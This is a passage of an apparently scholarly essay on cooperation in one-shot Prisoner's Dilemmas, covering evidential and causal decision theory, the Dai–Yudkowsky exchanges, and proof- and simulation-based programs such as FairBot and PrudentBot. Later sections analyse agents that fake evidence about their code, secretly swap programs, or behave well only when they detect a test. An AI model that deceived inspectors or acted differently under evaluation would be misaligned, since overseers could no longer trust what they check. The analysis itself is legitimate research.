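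Choices can also be correlated because one player predicts the other. Christiano uses "reciprocity" for a correlation between the agent's decision and the other player's belief about it, as with the alien who reads Alice's code. He distinguishes this from direct correlation, which comes from similar deliberation. Their contributions to a − b add up, so an agent may have reason to cooperate with an opponent who is slightly similar and slightly perceptive, even if neither property would be enough alone. Christiano doubts that people can predict strangers well enough for reciprocity to matter much by itself.

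### The tickle defence

An agent can also screen off the correlation by observing herself. Suppose two players resemble each other because similar upbringings made them both trusting or both suspicious. If the agent already knows that she is trusting, she learns nothing more about the other player's upbringing by cooperating. Then a equals b, and EDT recommends defecting.

Philosophers developed this idea to rescue EDT from cases like the smoking lesion. If the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, a person who has noticed this urge, the "tickle", learns nothing more about her lesion by smoking, so EDT permits her to smoke. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Ellery Eells generalised the defence. Eells assumed that a hidden common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. An agent who knows her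 own beliefs and desires, her "metatickle", therefore already has all the information that her act could give her about the cause. EDT then agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem and, by Lewis's argument, in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, which threatens the evidential case for cooperation.

One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, reasoned in much this way. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting paid more, and defected. Hofstadter answered that Buresh had treated the others as similar to himself in every step except the last, and that if they were like him, they would do the same calculation.

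This answer identifies what introspection must reveal for the defence to work. With an exact, deterministic copy, the two acts match whatever else the agent knows about herself, so a stays at 1 and b at 0 until she is certain what she will do. With a player who is similar but not a copy, her act remains evidence about the other's as long as the two share some step between inclination and act and she doesn't yet know where that step leads. If they share only a temperament she has already noticed, her act gives her no further evidence about the other player's. This is more likely between players of different designs than between copies. Kollin's case for conditional probability faces the same difficulty.

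Huttegger thinks the biggest gap in the original defence is its account of deliberation. Eells didn't make clear whether the beliefs in the metatickle are the ones the agent starts with or the ones she ends with. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the modern form of EDT, said they are the ones she ends with. Brian Skyrms then modelled deliberation as a loop in which the agent leans towards an act, updates her beliefs about the world, re-evaluates her options, and leans again. Skyrms showed that even under Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions, this process doesn't reliably lead EDT and CDT to recommend the same act.

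Huttegger changes one assumption that all three shared and obtains models in which the theories agree in more cases. They still conflict when an agent isn't sure she will carry out her decision. If these models describe rational deliberation correctly, an evidential reasoner who deliberates fully and trusts herself to act on her decision will defect against a similar player. A defender of cooperation would have to say that the agent should evaluate her options before deliberation removes the evidential link between her choice and the other player's, which is again an argument for updatelessness.

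### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist can accept any values of a and b and still defect. Lewis grants that people who cooperate with like-minded partners are justified in expecting cooperation in return, but denies that this is a reason to cooperate.

Hofstadter addresses the objection by supposing that the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. If the question were 507 ÷ 13, a player who first got 49 and then corrected it to 39 would change her opinion of what the envelopes contain, without thinking that their contents had changed. Hofstadter says that a player who switches from D to C should revise her opinion in the same way. Lewis could agree with all of this and still point out that revising her opinion doesn't increase her payoff.

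Evidentialists often appeal to results instead, asking why causal reasoners aren't rich if they are so rational. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that this shows little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. In his example, which involves a sequence of choices, EDT predictably does worse. A mixed population is another example, in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

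### Players whose designs are hidden

Suppose a fraction q of a large population consists of linked players, whose decisions always match, and the rest always defect. Players meet at random and can't tell who is linked. If the linked players cooperate, each gets 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3q. If they defect, everyone gets 1, so the linked players gain by cooperating when q exceeds 1/3. This is the evidential threshold with a = q and b = 0. For other payoffs, q must exceed (P − S)/(R − S).

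A player who always defects gets 4 from the linked players and 1 from the rest, for an average of 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. That is always 1 more than the linked players get.

| Share of linked players | Linked player's average if they all cooperate | Linked player's average if they all defect | Defector's average if the linked players cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
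| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 |

When the share is 0.2, the linked players should defect, so the defectors never collect their 1.6.

If the linked players are only similar to each other, q must be higher. Suppose a − b is 0.5 between any two of them. Against a random opponent the difference is 0.5q, so q must exceed 2/3 before any of them should cooperate. Doubt about the other player's type and doubt about the strength of the link both reduce this difference, and their effects multiply.

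The calculation also assumes that the game ends there. If higher payoffs let players multiply, the defectors' extra payoff of 1 increases their share until q falls to 1/3 and the linked players stop cooperating. Dai made this point about AI systems that can turn gains from defection into more resources or copies. He argued that the share of linked players would then have to be close to 1 from the start, because even one defector could set off a chain reaction.

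### The 2TDT-1CDT puzzle

Dai posed this puzzle in August 2009 as an objection to timeless decision theory (TDT). A host has built two AIs that run TDT and can't change their own code. One wants to maximise paperclips and the other staples. You submit a third AI of any design, and the other two read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. Dai's payoffs were 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting alone, but the standard payoffs lead to the same choices.

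If you submit a CDT agent, each TDT agent that plays has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent. Dai assumes those two are linked despite their different goals, so q is 1/2. Cooperating is worth 1.5 to each and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate. Your CDT agent defects and gets 4. If you submit a TDT agent, all three cooperate and yours gets 3. So you do better by submitting the CDT agent, even if you use TDT yourself. Dai concluded that TDT isn't reflectively consistent, meaning an agent who uses it would sometimes want to use a different decision theory.

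Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised TDT, compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT agents may rationally cooperate if they are unlikely to meet the cardboard, which then gets the better result without being any more rational than they are. But whoever submits the CDT agent, unlike the cardboard, has worked out how the TDT agents would respond. The TDT agents could foresee this, and might decide to defect whenever someone submits a CDT agent, to remove the incentive. Another participant replied that this threat has no effect if the CDT agent arises by random mutation, since mutations don't respond to incentives. Dai and Yudkowsky then tried to establish which side gets to settle its policy first, a gap in TDT that Yudkowsky called "the real key issue".

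Yudkowsky (2016) returns to the puzzle in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, where 99 agents use logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT, and one uses CDT. Every agent plays every other. With the standard payoffs, each LDT agent gets 98 × 3 = 294 by cooperating and would get only 99 if they all defected, while the CDT agent gets 99 × 4 = 396. Yudkowsky replies that CDT deserves no credit for this, because an LDT agent whose algorithm differs just enough to break the link, which he calls LDT-Prime, would do as well here and better in other problems. He also argues that the contest is unfair, because 98 opponents mirror an LDT agent's choice and nobody mirrors the CDT agent's, so the two agents face different consequences for the same act.

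He nevertheless concedes that the tournament seems natural or realistic, and that even his own illustration of unfairness refutes the general claim that LDT agents get rich in a strictly wider class of fair problems. Dai's later version of the same puzzle is the mixed population in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

The payoffs in hidden populations help explain why a linked player might cooperate even though unlinked defectors do better. She expects 3q if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. She can't get the unlinked defector's 1 + 3q, because she can't choose to be unlinked.

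LDT-Prime makes this harder to accept, because it differs from the others only slightly. If a small difference in code is enough to break the link, any player who can arrange one has a reason to do so. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2009, and thought that a player might get away with defecting for sufficiently unusual reasons, but not by deliberately adding noise to its reasoning, since everyone else in its group would do the same. On this view, a player may be independent from the start but can't become independent by planning to. The argument is persuasive for copies, but for players who are only similar, it assumes that they would all notice the same opportunity, which is part of what needs proving.

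### The 2009 exchange between Yudkowsky and Dai

In another discussion that year, Yudkowsky stated TDT's rule for one-shot play. A TDT agent cooperates if supposing that its algorithm returns "cooperate", given what it knows, raises the probability that the other player cooperates by enough to justify cooperating at the given payoffs. With the standard payoffs, this is the condition that a − b exceed 1/3, but the agent obtains a and b by supposing different outputs of its algorithm instead of by treating its act as evidence. The rule does not require TDT agents to cooperate with each other in every case. If one of them wrongly believes that they are independent, it will defect, and the other, if it knows about this mistake, has no reason to cooperate either.

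Dai argued that the designers of two AIs should both want their AIs to defect, because the designers' own minds aren't logically related. Yudkowsky thought this argument undermined itself, because Dai was predicting that every designer would follow the same logic to his conclusion, and so was already treating their decisions as dependent.

Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a link requires knowledge of source code. Dai asked how two AIs from different planets could learn anything about each other's designs if nobody could prove what code they ran and an AI could fake any evidence about itself almost perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was guessing the other player's code every time he predicted that it would defect. Linkage doesn't require anyone to study a program, only grounds for expecting two lines of reasoning to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky said that if the first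 three encounters between alien civilisations all ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to end that way too, even though the civilisations had never been in contact.

Yudkowsky is right that people can have evidence about a stranger's reasoning without seeing code, but his example is weaker than his argument requires. Three cases of mutual cooperation would suggest that civilisations tend to cooperate, which raises both a and b. They would not show that a civilisation that decided to defect should expect its partner to defect. A record of other people's choices can even reduce a − b, as in the example of the third player.

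Dai continued the argument with the example of a player whose brain lesion makes him defect but doesn't affect his skill at building AIs. If everyone else cooperates, he takes "everyone else's lunch money". Yudkowsky answered that this works only if such lesions are rare and unpredictable. Once defectors are common enough, TDT agents lose confidence that they are facing each other and defect as well. Dai then imagined XDT, a design like TDT except that it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that because people's intuitions differ, some designers will build TDT and others XDT, and those who build XDT will do better. He asked how building XDT could then be the wrong decision, and neither of them had an answer. Both wanted a formal theory of logical correlation before trusting their intuitions further.

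Yudkowsky and Dai came closer to agreement about whether a CDT agent would convert to TDT. Yudkowsky had suggested that agents with many different starting points would converge on TDT. Dai replied that an agent that always defects won't convert unless it can give others trustworthy evidence that it has. If they can't see the change, they will treat the agent as before. Converting can then only make it cooperate where it would have defected, which lowers its payoff by 1 each time.

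A causal reasoner has a causal reason to convert if others can see that it has converted. Suppose a TDT opponent defects against a known CDT agent but cooperates with one that it can see has converted. Converting raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 3 if the opponent sees the conversion and lowers it to 0 if the opponent doesn't. Let v be the chance that the opponent sees it. If the agent can't tell whether the opponent has seen it, converting changes its expected payoff by 2v − (1 − v), which is a gain when v is greater than 1/3. If the agent can tell, it does better to convert only partly, cooperating with those who have read its new code and defecting against everyone else.

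Yudkowsky accepted that pure CDT agents would convert to TDT only partly. In his example, an agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning will follow TDT towards anyone who inspects its code after seven, but keep using CDT towards anyone who inspected it earlier. He thought humans would find that distinction silly and adopt TDT outright, since they are not pure causal reasoners to begin with. Dai suspected that a CDT agent would refuse to convert fully as long as it saw any chance of meeting someone who couldn't learn its code, and that it would approach TDT as that chance went to zero.

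## Cooperating on the strength of a proof or a simulation

An agent that can read its opponent's code can try to prove what the program will return, or run it to find out, instead of guessing from how similar the two agents are. Its action then depends on what it can establish about the opponent's action, so the two programs can be as different as their designers like. CliqueBot also reads its opponent's code, but only to compare it with its own.

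### FairBot and the apparent circle

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a number can encode a program, PA can express and prove claims about what programs return. Vladimir Slepnev discovered how FairBot plays against itself and wrote the proof in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues reproduced with his permission.

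If FairBot meets a program that always cooperates, there is a short proof that the program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and both players get 3. If it meets a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects and both get 1.

When a FairBot plays a second FairBot, both cooperate, but this result is hard to predict. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first. To prove that the other cooperates, a FairBot would seem to have to prove that the other has proved that it cooperates, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After around five minutes of discussion, about 95% of them predicted that both programs would defect.

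### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for the statement that PA can prove P. The theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable in PA, then PA can prove the statement. People who rely on PA assume that whatever it proves is true, but PA can't prove this about itself in general. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1. This is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

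The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose PA proves □P → P. A standard construction in logic yields a sentence Ψ that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "if Ψ is provable, then P". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the equivalent sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P" is provable too.
2. If Ψ is provable, PA can also prove that it is provable, by checking the proof.
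3. From steps 1 and 2, P is provable. Since □P → P, P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if Ψ is provable, then P. That is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and by step 4, P follows.

The self-reference in Ψ does the work that an endless series of proofs about proofs would otherwise have to do.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two people have each written a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues show that PA can prove each of these lines:

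1. □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first does.
2. □B → A, because the first FairBot follows the same rule.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves A and proves B. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates, and both players get 3.

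The derivation uses no facts about the programs except the rules in lines 1 and 2, so the programs can differ in comments, variable names and programming language. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems. It is enough that both systems contain a common core for which Löb's theorem holds, and that the core can prove that both systems contain it.

The derivation would also work with cooperation and defection swapped. Critch and colleagues call a length-limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs prove that they will both defect, and so they do, even though CUPOD seems more generous because it cooperates when it finds no proof. Oesterheld explains to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. A designer therefore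 has to make the program look for a proof of the good outcome.

### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot never gets 0 against any program.

Consistency alone would not protect FairBot from exploitation. Suppose FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but it isn't sound. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The unsound system proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. The opponent actually defects and gets 4, while FairBot gets 0.

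If the proof system is sound, two FairBots are in program equilibrium. A player can get 4 only by defecting while the other cooperates, and no program can do this against FairBot, so neither player can improve on 3 by switching programs. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that always cooperates still gets 3, because FairBot can cooperate with programs of other designs. By contrast, any switch away from a pair of CliqueBots lowers the player's payoff by at least 2, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

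Critch uses FairBot to raise a problem for causal decision theory. In the example, two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist might think that each program should print "defect". But a program that printed "defect" would have different code, and the other FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. As with CliqueBot, the code has its effect before either program prints anything, so a causal decision theorist can take that effect into account when choosing which program to submit.

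### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect and get 4. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, because almost anything can be treated as an unconditional cooperator. Their deliberately silly example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, yet nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by spreading it. The answer might change if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

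In evidential terms, FairBot establishes that a, the chance that cooperation meets with cooperation, is 1, but it ignores b, the chance that defection does. An unconditional cooperator has a b of 1 as well, so defecting is better. PrudentBot adds a test that bears on b:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect":
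        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

DefectBot is the program that always defects, and PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets a payoff of 4. It cannot be exploited, for the same reason that FairBot cannot.

The test needs the added axiom because some partners worth cooperating with defect only when their own proof search fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything and PA can't prove its own consistency. PA+1 can, because it includes the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.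 Two PrudentBots therefore pass each other's test, and the rest of the argument for their cooperation is the same as for two FairBots. If the test used only PA, they would defect against each other.

PrudentBot needs a third program such as DefectBot. Suppose instead that a program's act depended only on what PA can prove about its opponent's act towards it. If PA proved that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA would also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. PA would then prove the same thing about FairBot's act as about an unconditional cooperator's, so the program would have to treat them alike.

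The test is only a proxy for b. PrudentBot would cooperate unnecessarily with a program that defects against DefectBot but cooperates with everyone else. PrudentBot also isn't the best choice against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, an unconditional cooperator gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1.

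### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues propose a program that tries to prove a weaker claim than FairBot does. They call it CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(opponent) = Cooperate,
                  then opponent(CIMCIC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

To cooperate, FairBot needs a proof that the opponent will cooperate, while CIMCIC needs only a proof that the opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. Against an exact copy, this proof is trivial because both halves of the conditional are the same statement. Oesterheld tells Filan that CIMCIC is perhaps the simplest proof-based program to understand, since it needs no unusual logic. If the copy has extra spaces or a rearranged condition, proving that both programs return the same act is still fairly easy.

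CIMCIC is unexploitable too. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

Functional decision theory requires working out what would happen if a function returned something that it doesn't return, and it has no settled way to do this. CIMCIC avoids the problem by using the ordinary conditional of logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. CIMCIC never cooperates merely because PA has proved that it defects. Such a proof would make the conditional trivially provable, so CIMCIC would cooperate and PA would have proved something false, which a sound PA can't do. The conditional contains no information about what the opponent does if CIMCIC defects, so CIMCIC, like FairBot, cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

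### The ε-grounded FairBot

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as opaque as a large neural network, but running it is easy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that usually runs its opponent and copies the result, but sometimes cooperates without looking, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
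    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(εGroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the probability that the chain continues beyond n runs is (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The average chain length is 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 exceeds 50. The last run returns "cooperate" and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

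To see whether an opponent gains by defecting, suppose it cooperates with probability x. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. With the standard payoffs, the opponent's expected payoff is

1 − x + 3y = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

If ε is below 2/3, this increases with x, so the opponent does best by always cooperating and gets 3. If ε is above 2/3, the opponent does best by always defecting and gets 1 + 3ε, which is more than 3. At exactly 2/3, the opponent gets 3 whatever x is. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if neither ε exceeds 2/3, as Oesterheld (2022) states for this payoff table. The chain ends as long as at least one of the two has an ε above zero.

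This is the earlier condition on λ, the degree to which one agent's strategy follows another's. When the opponent raises x, y rises by 1 − ε times as much, so λ is 1 − ε, which must be at least 1/3. The designer sets λ here, whereas it is hard to estimate between agents that merely resemble each other.

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Its payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
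|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it has probability ε of cooperating with a constant defector. A smaller ε reduces that loss but lengthens the chain. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions long running times as a weakness.

### Searching for proofs of limited length

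The original FairBot isn't really a program, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, so its search could go on forever. A usable version, FairBot_k, checks every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. The derivation from Löb's theorem doesn't automatically carry over to this version, because the proof of cooperation might be longer than k characters.

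Critch proved that for large enough k it does fit. Let □_n P mean that P has a proof of at most n characters, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. His version of Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □_f(k) P(k) → P(k) for all k, then it proves P(k) for all k above some threshold.

The function f(k) must grow sufficiently faster than log k. For two copies of FairBot_k, P(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k. The argument works because one proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k adds roughly the number of characters needed to write k, which grows only as log k, so the limit k eventually exceeds the proof's total length.

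Critch also covers programs with different code and different limits. They cooperate if both limits are above some threshold and each program searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

Search time is a more practical obstacle. If a program tries texts in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on how each program is written, so it is harder to make the search fast when designers have more freedom to write their programs differently.

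Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize the theory of length-limited programs in the proof assistant Lean, including the result that FairBot cooperates with itself. They prove computer-checked theorems about what the programs would do, but don't run the programs because the searches, though finite, are impractically long.

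They also found that a limit on proof length causes particular trouble for PrudentBot, because its test requires a proof that another program's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search limit. Their example, AntiBot, looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding a proof would therefore make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system contains no such proof. AntiBot therefore defects, but the system cannot prove this in k characters or fewer.

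PrudentBot originally used PA+1 to deal with failed searches. According to Duclaux and colleagues, programs with limited searches cannot use a stronger system, only a higher limit. Whether the necessary proofs fit within the limit depends on the minimum length of a system's proof that it contains no contradiction of a given length, which is an open problem. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for length-limited programs with the right parameters. Critch's theorem confirms this for FairBot, but it remains unproven for PrudentBot.

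Proofs can also support cooperation between programs that randomise. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two such programs with q = 0.9 play each other, mutual cooperation occurs at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent. But each program still needs a proof about the other's code, and Oesterheld wonders in the interview with Filan how many real programs allow such a proof. Filan treats the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs that agents might have about each other, but he isn't sure that such beliefs satisfy something like Löb's theorem, as this would require.

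### What simulation can achieve

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues published results on how much programs can achieve by running each other. The original ε-grounded FairBot has difficulty with three or more players because its simulations can multiply faster than they end. With three players, if each run simulates both other players with probability 1 − ε and ε is below 1/2, the probability that the process ever finishes is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

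Their solution limits in advance how deep each program's simulations can go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Every simulated program then has a lower count, so the process ends with probability 1. The average running time can still be infinite because the programs repeat the same simulations many times, but storing the results makes it finite.

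The simulations resemble the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and each program can reward or punish what the others did in them. If all the programs read the same random sequence, they can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. This is essentially the whole range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and the programs don't have to compare source code to reach it.

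If each program has its own random sequence, the programs can't achieve some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, however, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. It can use its random numbers to make all of another pirate's simulations on a given occasion show the same action. Each of the other two pirates then sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what the first pirate actually does. If they respond to a defection by hiring a lawyer, they both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages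 about 10.66. Both figures exceed 10, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that more sophisticated simulations can't fix this, as long as programs use each other's code only by running it and don't refuse to halt as a punishment.

This limit doesn't affect the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Even without shared random numbers, the programs can reach the full range of strictly individually rational payoffs in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The standard table has this form, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

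### Access to the other agent's code

Programs that use proofs or simulations can cooperate without being similar, but each must read the code that the other will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their setting, and say their results don't yet imply that rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

Duclaux and colleagues show how much cooperation depends on this premise. In their model, programs may receive only partial information about each other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but returns whichever act the player prefers. The paper proves that if both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In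 the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Better proofs or more simulations can't help, because the other player need not run the program that was proved or simulated to cooperate. Dai's 2009 example of AIs from different planets that could fake any evidence about themselves fits this case.

Imperfect detection can deter a swap. Suppose two players each show the other a FairBot, but one secretly runs a program that defects instead. If the other side discovers the swap with probability d and then defects, the cheat's expected payoff is 1d + 4(1 − d), or 4 − 3d. An honest player would get 3, so cheating is unprofitable if d is at least 1/3. But the honest player's FairBot can now be exploited, because it gets 0 whenever a swap goes unnoticed.

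Testing a program's behaviour is a weaker substitute for reading its code, because a program that behaves well on every test input may still defect on others. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real encounter. Simulation-based programs meet this condition in theory, because a simulated program can't tell from its inputs that it is in a simulation. If the real game had any detectable feature that the simulation lacked, a program could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game.

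For human organisations, Critch and colleagues suggest mutual inspection as a substitute. In their example, two institutions each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Their representatives inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a prediction that both will cooperate, with their findings attached. Each institution reads the document, concludes that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates, which makes the prediction true. The reasoning is circular in much the same way as the FairBots' proof. The document doesn't bind either institution to cooperate, and it works only if the findings are accurate and the policies remain in force after the inspection.

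## Which designs cooperate with which

FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CliqueBot all cooperate with their own copies. A robust program should also cooperate with a program of a different design, even if one relies on proofs and the other on simulation. In 2022 Oesterheld showed that the first four programs cooperate with each other, with one adjustment to PrudentBot.

### The compatibility theorem

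The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with every opponent with probability at least ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least some threshold θ.

His theorem assumes the standard payoffs, 0 < ε ≤ 2/3, and θ ≤ 1 − ε. Any two of the four programs then cooperate with each other, and every such pair is a program equilibrium.

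FairBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot each cooperate with copies of themselves and with one another, which gives four pairs of copies and six mixed pairs. Of the mixed pairs, Barasz and colleagues had already proved that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and Critch and colleagues had proved that FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC. Oesterheld added PrudentBot with CIMCIC, and the ε-grounded FairBot with each of the other three.

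When ε is at most 2/3, no player can average more than 3 against any of the four programs. Two cooperating programs earn 3 each, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair is an equilibrium. With a higher ε, FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot would still cooperate, but FairBot's player could do better by submitting DefectBot.

### A proof search against a simulation

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot have almost nothing in common as programs. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. Let G be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws. PA can prove each of these lines:

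1. □G → F, because FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does.
2. F → G, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's act. If F is true, it cooperates in both cases.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves G. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes F true. By line 2, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, so both players get 3.

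PA's language describes whole numbers, not random events, so Oesterheld treats the ε-grounded FairBot as a deterministic program that receives an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are all 0. The proof of line 2 then has only two cases, strings that begin with 000 and strings that don't.

The ε-grounded FairBot can run FairBot only if FairBot's search eventually stops, a complication Oesterheld sets aside. Line 2 holds for any limit on FairBot's search, so Critch's length-limited version of Löb's theorem gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

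CIMCIC's pairing with the ε-grounded FairBot is even simpler. CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This statement is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, and it follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's definition, without Löb's theorem.

The proof that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate needs one extra step, because PrudentBot must first establish that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. Suppose PA proved that DefectBot cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC would then cooperate, and PA could prove that it does, so PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, can therefore prove that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

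### When PrudentBot's threshold is too high

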